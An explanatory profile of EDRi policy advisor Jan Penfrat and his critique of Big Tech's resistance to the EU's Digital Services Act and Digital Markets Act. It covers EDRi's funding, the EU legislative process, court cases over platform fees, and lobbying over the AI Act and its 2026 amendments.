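# Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights on Big Tech and the EU AI Act

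## Who is Jan Penfrat, and what does he do at European Digital Rights?

Jan Penfrat is a senior policy advisor at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based association of civil-society groups that defends rights and freedoms online. He leads its work on platform regulation, which in practice means two European Union laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DSA governs how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and recommendations, and the DMA governs how the most powerful platforms may use their market position. In his articles, he argues that Big Tech, the largest technology companies (chiefly Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft), works to subvert those laws now that they are in force.

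The same argument could apply to the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The same institutions produced it, and technology companies lobbied on it too. But Penfrat's colleagues at EDRi have mostly handled it, so a reader who wants to know his own views has to distinguish his statements from theirs.

### Career

Penfrat holds master's degrees from the College of Europe in Belgium and Freiburg University in Germany. He started out as a policy consultant for the lobbying firm EUTOP, according to EDRi, before becoming a critic of lobbying. After EUTOP, he became a freelance technology reporter at Golem.de, a German IT magazine, where he covered internet regulation, IT security and open-source software. He also co-founded the Privacy Training Center, a Belgian non-profit. According to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, he has also worked as an independent IT security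 trainer.

EDRi (2019) announced his arrival on 12 February 2019, with the same title he has now. His first portfolio was broader than his current one, covering platforms, disinformation, surveillance, telecommunications and "e-evidence", the EU's plan for cross-border access to electronic data in criminal cases. EDRi's *Our Team* now lists him for the DSA, the DMA, disinformation and surveillance advertising, critics' name for advertising that relies on tracking and profiling people. On 27 November 2026, BeLibre (2026), a group concerned with privacy, security and digital sovereignty, announced that he was joining its board.

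### What EDRi is and who pays for it

EDRi dates from June 2002. It had 47 full members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its varied members include the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, the Austrian privacy group noyb, Wikimedia's German branch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation from the United States. In May 2025, their annual General Assembly adopted a strategy running to 2030, and one of its five objectives is "countering the dominance of tech giants". Penfrat's hostility to Big Tech is therefore part of his paid work as well as a personal opinion.

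The Brussels office had 19 full-time employees and one part-timer at the end of 2025, and much of their work is lobbying. That year EDRi and nine other organisations wrote privately to the two Commission vice-presidents responsible for competition and technology about enforcement of the DMA. EDRi also took part in a closed-door session of the Commission's high-level group on the same law. It met regularly with the members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. It trained sympathetic members on a reform of Europol, the EU's police agency, and, by its own account, persuaded one of the lead negotiators to switch to rejecting it outright. It also filed formal complaints against platforms and helped put up billboards around the Commission's headquarters. The MacArthur Foundation's *Defending Online Rights and Freedoms*, a funder's profile of the network, credits EDRi with giving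 its member groups access to behind-the-scenes contacts.

All this cost about €2.39 million in 2025, of which €670,410 went on advocacy. Technology companies spend far more, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, which put their lobbying of the EU institutions at €151 million a year, with Meta alone above €10 million. Those totals come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups with views close to EDRi's, though they worked from the companies' own entries in the EU's lobby register. Register entries are themselves rough. For 2020, EDRi declared lobbying costs of between €300,000 and €399,999 and the equivalent of 5.5 full-time lobbyists, but LobbyFacts' *European Digital Rights (EDRi)* warned that both figures looked unusually high and might be over-declared.

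EDRi took in €2,467,057 in 2025. Foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and Germany's Stiftung Mercator, gave 72%. Members' and observers' fees brought in 5%, individual donors gave 2%, and companies gave 17%. None of the five Big Tech firms is on the list of donors, but some of their competitors are. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave €109,332, and DuckDuckGo, a search engine, gave €42,838. Both stand to gain when the DMA forces Google and Apple to offer users a choice of browser or search engine. Together they made up about 6% of EDRi's income, which is too little to explain its positions but enough that a reader should know about the gifts.

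The largest single contribution of the year was €250,000 from the telecoms company Vodafone Germany. EDRi's *Funding* limits corporate money to 30% of the yearly budget and any single corporate donation to 7.5% of the previous year's total income. EDRi was well below the 30% limit. The Vodafone gift is harder to reconcile with the 7.5% limit, which it would meet only if EDRi's 2024 income had reached €3.3 million, about a third more than in 2025. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as one payment for several years. EDRi states that accepting a donation implies no endorsement of the donor, and it had opposed the telecoms industry before. An article that EDRi files under Penfrat's name calls the industry's wish to charge online content providers a fee "ludicrous".

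EDRi is an interested party. It has named adversaries in its strategy, has donors who like its work, and has a reason to present its lobbying as effective. Its reports are not neutral evidence, even though the companies it criticises have larger and more direct financial interests.

### Who speaks for EDRi on AI

In 2022, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, Sarah Chander led EDRi's work on the law and Ella Jakubowska worked on the regulation of biometric data, meaning data about bodily features such as the face. The European AI & Society Fund, one of EDRi's donors, describes both roles in its *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*. EDRi (2024) announced Jakubowska's appointment as head of policy in February of that year, and she still counts the AI Act among her specialities. EDRi's advisor on AI is now Blue Duangdjai Tiyavorabun, who has a technical master's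 degree in the subject. In June 2026 EDRi advertised for another senior advisor on "AI, digitalisation and power", on a one-year contract.

Some of EDRi's positions on AI have no single author. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (June 2026), which analyses the amendments to the AI Act, was a joint effort that the Brussels office coordinated, with large contributions from Access Now, Amnesty International, the European Center for Not-for-profit Law and the German-based group AlgorithmWatch.

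Penfrat's published work fits this division of labour. Apart from the notice of his hiring, EDRi's website lists five articles under his name. They cover a complaint against Meta, the conduct of Meta and X, corporate resistance to the DSA and DMA, the telecoms fee and the commercial use of medical records. None is about the AI Act. In the annual report for 2025, the statement accompanying the AI chapter comes from Tiyavorabun, while Penfrat's is about "gatekeeper power and monopolisation" across the digital industry. That phrase could cover AI companies, but it does not express a view on any particular article of the AI Act.

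### How an EU law is made, and where lobbyists get in

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole power to propose most EU laws. Its officials consult, estimate the likely effects and write a draft. Lobbyists value this stage because keeping a clause out of a draft is easier than removing it later, and because few outsiders have seen the text yet.

In January 2025 the Commission extended the duty to disclose meetings with lobbyists from about 400 top officials to around 1,500 (Euronews, 2025). Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU’s ear* (2026) counted 27,523 logged meetings between December 2024, when Commission president Ursula von der Leyen began her second term, and May 2026. That is more than in the whole of her first five-year term, but much of the rise may be due to nearly four times as many officials reporting. The share of meetings by type of visitor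 is more informative. Non-governmental organisations had 16% of the Commission's meetings in the first four months of the new term, according to Euronews (2025).

The draft then goes to two bodies that can both amend it. In the European Parliament, a committee appoints a lead negotiator, the rapporteur, and the other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs. These few people draft and negotiate most of the amendments, so they are the obvious people for lobbyists to meet. Digital Watch reported that technology companies declared 232 meetings with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, compared with 146 with the Commission. It also reported that 437 of their lobbyists held badges giving access to Parliament's buildings.

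The Council of the EU, where the 27 national governments sit, is harder to watch. Diplomats go through the text line by line in working groups while the government holding the rotating presidency writes compromise versions. Lobbyists approach the diplomats through each country's permanent representation in Brussels, and they also lobby ministries at home before a government has fixed its position, as Pulse-Z describes. A paper from the Council of the EU (2026) collects the kind of material they try to influence: written comments from 21 governments on one compromise text amending the AI Act. Belgium supported the aim of a Spanish proposal for a new ban but did not want it to delay everything else, and Germany called its own views preliminary. Knowing about such hesitation helps companies and campaign groups decide which governments to lobby.

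Once Parliament and Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in trilogues, closed three-way talks that settle the final wording. Outsiders cannot attend, so they depend on leaked drafts and contacts they have built up, which favours anyone who can afford to keep people in Brussels for years. Parliament and Council must still vote to approve the result, but they seldom reopen it.

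The pace varies a great deal. The AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force. The Commission proposed the first major amendment on 19 November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), written for the Parliament's research service, and negotiators agreed on a text less than six months later, on 7 May 2026.

Lobbying also continues after a law is adopted, as the Commission writes guidelines on what its terms mean, industry-heavy committees draft technical standards, and regulators decide whom to investigate. Most of Penfrat's work on the DSA and DMA is now at this stage.

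### The three laws

The DSA came into force in November 2022 and has applied to the largest services since August 2023 and to nearly all others since 17 February 2024. It requires online platforms to act on notices of illegal content, tell users why they removed a post, and not show minors advertising based on profiling. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, for instance to elections or fundamental rights, and offer at least one way of ordering content that does not use profiling. The Commission supervises these services and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, while national regulators oversee most of the rest.

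The DMA, in force since 1 November 2022, addresses market power. The Commission designates companies as gatekeepers when other businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. It named the first six in September 2023: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. They had to comply by March 2024. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a rival's, or combine a person's data from several of its services without consent. It must let users remove preinstalled apps, and large messaging services must offer interoperability, so that people on a competing service can message their users. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

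The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans certain practices, such as "social scoring" that leads to unjustified treatment of people; the first bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Makers of high-risk systems, for example in hiring, credit scoring or policing, must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Some of the organisations that use these systems must first assess the effect on people's rights. Some lower-risk uses need only be transparent, so a chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a label. The Act leaves everything else, such as spam filters, largely alone. The EU presents the law as strong because companies must assess and reduce risks under threat of heavy fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will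 they?* (2026).

General-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include those behind chatbots, have been subject to separate rules since 2 August 2025. Their developers must document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus*. But after the 2026 amendment, users of these systems need not begin their rights assessments until 2 December 2027, according to Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026).

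## How does Penfrat say technology companies resist EU law, and what does he want instead?

Penfrat made his main case in EDRi's *Delay, depress, destroy* (2024), a guest article that Euronews first published on 7 March, the day the DMA became fully applicable. He recalled that in 2022 the major technology trade associations had praised the DSA and DMA as significant achievements. Now, he argued, Amazon, Apple, Meta and TikTok were undermining both laws. By his account, three of them were suing the Commission, while Apple relied on what he called malicious compliance, which means obeying the letter of a law while ignoring or sabotaging its purpose.

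The title comes from his verdict on the lawsuits. He wrote that some seemed to have no merit except to delay the Commission's enforcement, weaken the laws' potential to reduce market power and destroy the laws' good image with the public. He granted that anyone may go to court. His charge is therefore about motive, which outsiders can seldom prove. But it also implies that the cases were weak and that they delayed enforcement, and outsiders can now check both claims.

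### Amazon's challenge to its status

Amazon sued the Commission in July 2023 for designating its store a "very large online platform", the DSA's term for services with more than 45 million users. According to Penfrat, Amazon argued that the heaviest duties were meant for businesses that make their money from advertising, and that it is a shop. He replied that the DSA explicitly covers e-commerce sites, however they earn their money.

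Pingen (2025), in *GC*, notes that Amazon had itself reported a user count above the threshold. In court it argued that the rule behind its designation infringed its rights to conduct a business, property, equal treatment, free expression and confidentiality. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, rejected all these arguments on 19 November 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the judges accepted that the duties interfere with the freedom to run a business and may be expensive. But they held that lawmakers were entitled to conclude that any platform of that size, including a marketplace, could expose large numbers of people to illegal content or harm consumers. The judges gave similar reasons for upholding the public archive of advertisements, researchers' access to data and the duty to offer recommendations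 without profiling.

So Penfrat was right that size matters, not the business model. Amazon has appealed, according to MLex's *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, and the Commission has too, even though it won. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission argues that the judges should not have let Amazon use a "plea of illegality", a way to challenge a general law while contesting a decision that applies it. If the Commission succeeds, companies will find it harder to challenge the DSA this way.

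### Meta, TikTok and the supervisory fee

Meta and TikTok went to court over the fee that the DSA charges the largest platforms for their own supervision. Penfrat counts this fee among the wins of EDRi and its allies during the drafting. Each year the Commission estimates its supervision costs for the next year and divides them among the platforms, largely in proportion to their monthly users. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income and passes any excess on to companies still below their caps. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained about this from the start, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok launch legal case against EC over Digital Services Act* (2024).

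Cyprus Mail's *Meta and TikTok challenge tech fees in second highest EU court* (2025) covers the June 2025 hearing, where Meta's lawyer told the judges that the company was willing to pay its fair share but still did not know how the Commission had calculated it. TikTok's lawyer accused the Commission of counting people twice when they switched between a phone and a laptop. Both companies objected that the Commission had used the whole group's finances instead of the subsidiary's. The Commission's lawyer answered that a subsidiary can draw on its group's resources.

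The companies won in September 2025 on a point of procedure. The Commission had estimated user numbers with data from two outside firms and attached its method to each company's fee decision. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data. But it held that the method was so essential to the fee that the Commission had to set it out in a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that requires the Commission to consult national experts and allows Parliament and the Council to object. The court annulled the decisions without ruling on double counting or group profits. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, describe these as procedural wins that sidestepped the platforms' main complaints.

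The judges found no fault with the duty to pay and left the fees in force while the Commission corrects its method, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission has up to 12 months to do so from the day the judgments become final. It appealed against the Meta ruling on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. The TikTok ruling is also under appeal.

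More cases followed, and eleven were pending at the end of March 2026, covering three years of fees, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Google, Amazon, the pornography site Stripchat and the German fashion retailer Zalando had joined Meta and TikTok, so the companies suing were no longer all giants or all foreign. In the newer suits, the companies again dispute group profits and user counts, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

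The companies won the first two fee cases, so it is hard to call those cases meritless. The cases also have not visibly slowed enforcement. Every company paid its 2025 fee by the deadline, for a total of €54.8 million. The European Commission spent €15.7 million less on supervision in 2025 than it had forecast, partly because it recruited staff later than planned. The risk to enforcement is in the future, since the judges feared that immediate refunds could leave the Commission without the means to supervise anyone.

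### Penfrat's sums

To show how little the fee affects the companies, Penfrat compared it with their profits and concluded that both were paying "way below" the maximum. He gave Meta's annual profit as $47 billion and ByteDance's as $2 billion. His own figures contradict the claim for TikTok, because the maximum of 0.05% of $2 billion is $1 million and the fee was €3.9 million. Either the Commission charged almost four times the legal limit or the profit figure was wrong.

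The profit figure he used was wrong. The cap is based on the group's worldwide profit in the preceding financial year, so the cap on the 2023 fee uses 2022 profit. ByteDance's net income in 2022 was $15 billion, according to TMTPost's *ByteDance Overseas Active Users Said to Jump 40% in 2022*, which cited a report by The Information. Meta's accounts show net income of $23.2 billion for 2022, about half the figure he used.

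| Company | Fee for 2023 | Profit given by Penfrat | Cap on that profit | Net income in 2022 | Cap on that income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €11 million | $47 billion | $23.5 million | $23.2 billion | $11.6 million |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | €3.9 million | $2 billion | $1 million | $15 billion | $7.5 million |

The correction reverses his result. TikTok paid a little over half its maximum, while Meta seems to have paid at or very near its own. This also helps explain why TikTok's lawyer complained that the company was paying for other platforms as well as itself. Once a big company reaches its cap, the rest of its share moves to the others. Penfrat's broader point that these sums are pocket money still holds, since a company at the cap pays 50 cents of every $1,000 it earns in profit.

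### Apple and malicious compliance

The DMA is supposed to let iPhone owners decide which apps they install and where they get them. Penfrat wrote that Apple's compliance plan technically allowed rival app stores and browsers but did nothing to reduce Apple's power, because the company would still vet every app and charge developers a levy. He quoted developers who called the terms "abusive" and "extortion".

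He gave few details, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) gave more in its own attack on the plan. Apple would charge a "Core Technology Fee" of €0.50 on the most popular apps, even when they were sold through a rival's store. App makers who tried a rival store would lose their place in Apple's. Users would have to look deep in their settings for the option to use other stores, and Apple would disable apps from those stores if the phone left the EU for 30 days. Apple cites security, which may explain why it wants to vet apps. It is much harder to see how a fee on a competitor's sales protects anyone, so Penfrat's term seems fair in this case.

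The Commission opened investigations into Apple, Google and Meta soon after the DMA took full effect. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for a different breach, that of preventing developers from directing customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store. Penfrat was wrong to write that Apple was not fighting in court. In November 2023, about four months before his article, Apple had challenged the Commission's decision to designate it a gatekeeper, and the Free Software Foundation Europe, an EDRi member, has intervened against Apple.

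### Reputation, profiling and advertising

In 2024, Penfrat gave less evidence for "destroy" than for his other two verbs. His only example of a campaign against the laws' image was the lawsuits. He had a better example ten months later, in EDRi's *Meta and X are going rogue* (2025). The article, published under the organisation's name with Penfrat's at the foot, criticised Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for repeating talk of "institutionalised censorship" in Europe and offering to work with Donald Trump against it. It rejected the charge of censorship because the DSA bans no type of political propaganda and does not make platforms automatically liable for every post. The law does require platforms to moderate openly, objectively and proportionately. EDRi had itself criticised parts of the DSA, which makes its defence of the law a little more credible.

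Penfrat's objection to surveillance advertising concerns consent. Privacy law had long accepted that a user's consent could justify using sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. The DSA bans platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people on such data, even with their consent. He called the ban a milestone because it acknowledged the limits of consent in this industry. In February 2024 EDRi and other groups gave the Commission evidence that LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, might be breaking it. That June, LinkedIn announced that advertisers in the EU could no longer target people through the LinkedIn groups they had joined. The change was small, but the campaigners' evidence had led to it without a fine.

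A later complaint addressed profiling in users' feeds as well as in advertising. EDRi, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, Germany's Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte and Convocation Design + Research accused Meta of breaking the DSA with "toxic, profiling-fueled feeds". This matters to Penfrat's wider argument because a platform can use the same data to choose both the advertisements and the posts a user sees.

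Penfrat's criticism extends beyond American companies. The telecoms fee he opposed would have benefited European network operators, and EDRi objected partly because it found the Commission's consultation full of biased questions. Another article that EDRi files under his name attacks the European Health Data Space, the Commission's plan for sharing medical records. It warned that Big Tech would profit and that doctors would become complicit in commercialising their patients' data without asking them.

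### What he wants instead

Penfrat's first demand is strict enforcement. The January 2025 article called it a grave mistake to slow, reduce or pause any DSA or DMA investigation because of American pressure. The Commission has continued its investigations since then, at a modest pace. By the end of 2025, it had opened 19 formal proceedings under the DSA and imposed one fine. That fine, €120 million against X, came two years after the Commission opened its case against the company. In January 2026, the Commission began another investigation of X, over sexually explicit images manipulated with its AI chatbot, Grok.

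Penfrat argues that even good enforcement would leave the core problem in place, which is that public debate, elections and some functions of the state depend on a few companies. He therefore wants governments to pay for alternatives. His models are the EU's Next Generation Internet programme, "but bigger", and two funders of open software, the NLnet Foundation and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. He wants the money to go to open software, hardware and standards, and none of it to "AI hyperscalers" or fast-growing start-ups that would end up copying the business models they were meant to replace.

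Some of the proposals are quite specific:

- an open search index, so that smaller search engines need not rely on Google's or Bing's
- an open browser engine, so that browser makers need not rely on Google's
- non-commercial social media such as Mastodon and the video service PeerTube, which belong to the "Fediverse", a network of independently run servers whose users can follow one another

A company like DuckDuckGo, which is one of EDRi's donors, could use such an index. The article gives no budget and does not explain how Mastodon would attract people whose friends are all on Instagram.

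Interoperability is the usual answer to that last difficulty. If a Mastodon user could exchange posts with someone on Instagram, neither would have to switch platforms. The DMA already requires this for large messaging services, but in April 2026 the Commission decided against extending it to social networks. It saw "no clear demand" and considered the task too complex for now. EFF replies in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up* (2026) that people cannot show demand for something no platform offers them, and that the Fediverse already runs on a shared protocol, ActivityPub. The point about demand is plausible but hard to test without trying interoperability. The point about the Fediverse is stronger. Connecting a few thousand cooperative servers is easier than connecting Facebook to its rivals against its will, but the Fediverse does prove that the basic engineering works.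 These are EFF's arguments, but the decision also hurts Penfrat's programme, because public money for Mastodon will achieve less if its users remain cut off from people on the large platforms.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed its own way to reduce dependence on foreign technology, the Cloud and AI Development Act. The act covers computing power that organisations rent over a network and need for both ordinary office software and training large AI models. The EU has too little of it and relies on non-EU suppliers, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The Commission wants to support research, speed up data-centre construction and give public bodies a common test of how free a cloud service is from foreign control, as Digital Watch's *EU proposes Cloud and AI Development Act* reports. It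 aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

On 17 October 2026 Penfrat (2026) announced on Mastodon that he and his colleague Chloé Berthélémy had written a first commentary on the proposal, which he said "represents everything that's wrong with Europe's current approach" to digital sovereignty. One reason may be that he had earlier made open, non-commercial infrastructure a condition of public funding, and a race to build data centres could easily favour the hyperscalers he wanted to exclude. ARTICLE 19's *EU*, from a group that campaigns for free expression, similarly argues that Europe's problem is control of the cloud, so the law should deal with governance before expansion. *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy*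 (2026), by researchers at the University of Amsterdam, also raises concerns about the rapid spread of data centres and the little attention paid to its environmental and social effects.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, makes the opposite objection. Peters (2026), writing for the association in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, argues that the law would exclude trusted suppliers because of where they have their headquarters. The association calls the top two of the proposal's four levels of assurance "closed-market requirements". It also fears that governments could extend the rules to private companies such as banks and energy suppliers. It does support tripling capacity, which worries the Amsterdam researchers.

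Whether the proposal shuts out American companies depends on the level. Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future and Kristina Irion, an Amsterdam law professor, calculate in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that about 70% of public-sector activities would fall under the lowest level. The second level would still permit "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the big American providers. The third generally excludes foreign control, but the Commission could later exempt particular countries. On that reading, American companies would be shut out of only part of the remaining 30%, and Warso and Irion expect the law to preserve the status quo. They would rather make open source the default in public purchasing and have public bodies spread their contracts over several suppliers, which is close to what Penfrat asked for in 2025.

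European cloud companies are unhappy too. Lauwereys (2026) reports in *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency* that their association, CISPE, warned in July that most independent providers could not meet the conditions for digital sovereignty and that dependence on American technology would grow. The Commission answered that it looks at where companies designed, developed and made the technology in a service, whatever the provider's nationality. A small European host running American software could therefore fail the test, even though it is the sort of alternative the law is supposed to encourage.

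## How far did Big Tech shape the AI Act and its 2026 amendments?

Searches of the English and German press and of Penfrat's Mastodon account found nothing by him on lobbying over the AI Act, on the Act's delay or on "simplification". The closest they found to a position on AI legislation was his October post on the cloud proposal. In August, Penfrat (2026) posted about helping friends and family to "de-BigTechify their lives", but that post was about personal choices, not the law.

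The argument that companies shaped the AI Act to their wishes therefore comes from EDRi and the two campaign groups that did most of the research, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* argues that the 2026 amendments weakened the law before key safeguards had started to apply, and that lobbyists will now treat implementation as a second chance to remove duties they dislike. The record supports part of this. Large technology companies had extensive access, and several outcomes match their requests. But European governments and companies often wanted the same things, and binding rules for the biggest AI models survived.

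### The original law, 2021 to 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) draws on documents the group obtained about the first two years of lobbying. It describes years of direct pressure, covert groups, industry-funded experts and a late push by the US government. It concludes that companies succeeded in reducing safety obligations and won exemptions for some of their key products. Such documents are good evidence of what companies asked for but weaker evidence of why officials agreed, since officials seldom write down their reasons.

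In a text that PYMNTS republished, the group also counted at least 565 meetings on the AI Act between members of the European Parliament and business interests. The true number is probably higher, because at the time only committee chairs and the lead negotiators on a law had to publish their meetings. But "business interests" is a much wider category than Big Tech and can include banks, carmakers and small software firms. The count shows that business had access, but showing influence would require connecting particular meetings to particular amendments.

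The hardest fight was over general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI according to its use, so a model with thousands of possible uses did not fit. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Parliament proposed duties for the developers of such models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules and suggested codes of conduct instead, and their opposition nearly made the negotiations collapse.

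In *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, Corporate Europe Observatory attributed the three governments' turnaround to Big Tech, noting that the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had travelled to Europe to meet policymakers. Its study *Byte by byte* described executives meeting commissioners and heads of state before the trilogues.

Another explanation is that some governments hoped for a national champion, which gave them their own reason to resist strict rules, regardless of Google's lobbying. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two start-ups that were building their own models and argued that strict rules would hold them back. Mistral had a former French digital minister, Cédric O, as an adviser and shareholder. The two explanations are compatible, because American companies gained from having a European start-up argue against strict rules. In February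 2024, after the negotiations had ended, Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral. The investment makes the contrast between European champions and American giants less clear, though it does not prove that Microsoft had steered Mistral's lobbying.

The three governments lost on the main point, and if lobbying explains their resistance, it failed on that point too. The December 2023 deal put binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. The high threshold for the stricter duties spared smaller developers, which was some consolation for the start-ups.

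### The code of practice

The AI Act sets out the duties of model developers in broad terms, so the Commission's AI Office commissioned a code of practice to fill in the details, such as which risks a developer should test for. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the law, so its wording was worth lobbying over.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that Big Tech "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", as Agence Europe reported in *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The study concluded that the companies had succeeded in weakening the code. It quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU.

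Fortune (2025) reported in March that some members of Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act also feared that the Commission would weaken parts of it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. They had a stake in defending their own work, but they knew what they had meant by the text, which makes them better witnesses on this point than a campaign group.

The Commission published the final code in July 2025. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, while Meta refused and complained that it went beyond the law. Meta's lobbying had not produced a code it could accept. The other signatures are harder to interpret, because companies might sign either a reasonable code or one that requires little of them.

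### What the companies spend

Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* reports that, by the campaigners' count, the digital industry's EU lobbying budget rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. These totals cover every digital law, so they don't show how much was spent on the AI Act.

*Innovation or irrelevance*, from SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinationals, puts the 2025 lobbying spending of Big Tech in the strict sense (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft) at more than €35 million. That is a little under a quarter of the industry total, although the five also pay fees to trade associations that lobby for them. Their spending was still more than fifty times what EDRi spent on advocacy that year.

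Big Tech has access to officials as well as money to spend on lobbying. Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with Commission and Parliament officials than any single European company, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that Kitson (2026) summarises in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*. The comparison is between individual companies, so European industry as a whole could still have had more meetings than the three combined.

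AFP's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) reports that technology, energy and chemicals companies are spending more than ever to influence EU decisions. Their lobbying budgets rose as the EU turned towards deregulation, but either could have caused the other. Companies have more reason to hire lobbyists when the Commission is already reopening the laws that affect them.

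### The AI Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One part, the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act. The other, now usually called the Data Omnibus, covers data protection, online privacy and related laws.

The Commission proposed changing the AI Act mainly because the technical standards were late. A company can follow a recognised standard to show that its system is accurate or well supervised. Without standards, companies would have had to guess how much testing was enough to meet the high-risk rules from August 2026. The proposal therefore delayed those rules until standards and other support were available, by up to 16 months, according to *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Some governments had also not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules.

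The other reason was cost. The Commission said the whole package would save €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). A Commission official told reporters that "simplification is not deregulation", Cyprus Mail reported in *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025).

The late standards were a real problem, but the first solution, delaying the duties along with them, was a poor one. It would have given the companies whose experts sit on the standards committees little reason to hurry. The final deal set fixed dates instead.

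Parliament and the Council reached that deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council had given its final approval by 29 June, when EUbusiness published *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply only about five weeks later.

| Subject | Law as adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
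|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Systems in sensitive areas that the provider considers low-risk | Entry in a public database | Entry with less information |
| AI in machinery | AI Act duties apply directly | Safeguards move to machinery law |
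| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned |

The database matters because the AI Act lets companies classify some of their own systems. A company that sells software for hiring or policing may decide that its product does not pose a high risk, for instance because it does only a narrow clerical task, and so avoid most of the duties. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these companies to register their decision. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but cut the information companies must register. EDRi counts keeping the requirement as a win. It counts the cut as a loss because researchers and regulators will find it harder to check whether a company has classified its product correctly.

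The AI Act divides existing product-safety laws into two groups, and the amendment moved machinery from the first to the second. Manufacturers of products in the first group must meet the high-risk duties directly. For products in the second, the duties apply only after lawmakers or the Commission have written them into the product's own law. EDRi objects that machinery law deals with physical safety and could miss other harms, such as software that sets the pace of work or monitors staff.

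In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. Nothing records why it failed, so the driver cannot show who was at fault. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery law. Duties for other regulated products start the same month, so machinery workers will be worse off than everyone else only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules. Of all the amendments, this one appears to owe the least to Big Tech, because the companies that benefit most directly make forklifts and factory robots, and many of them are European.

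European companies had also asked for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, published a letter calling for a two-year pause.

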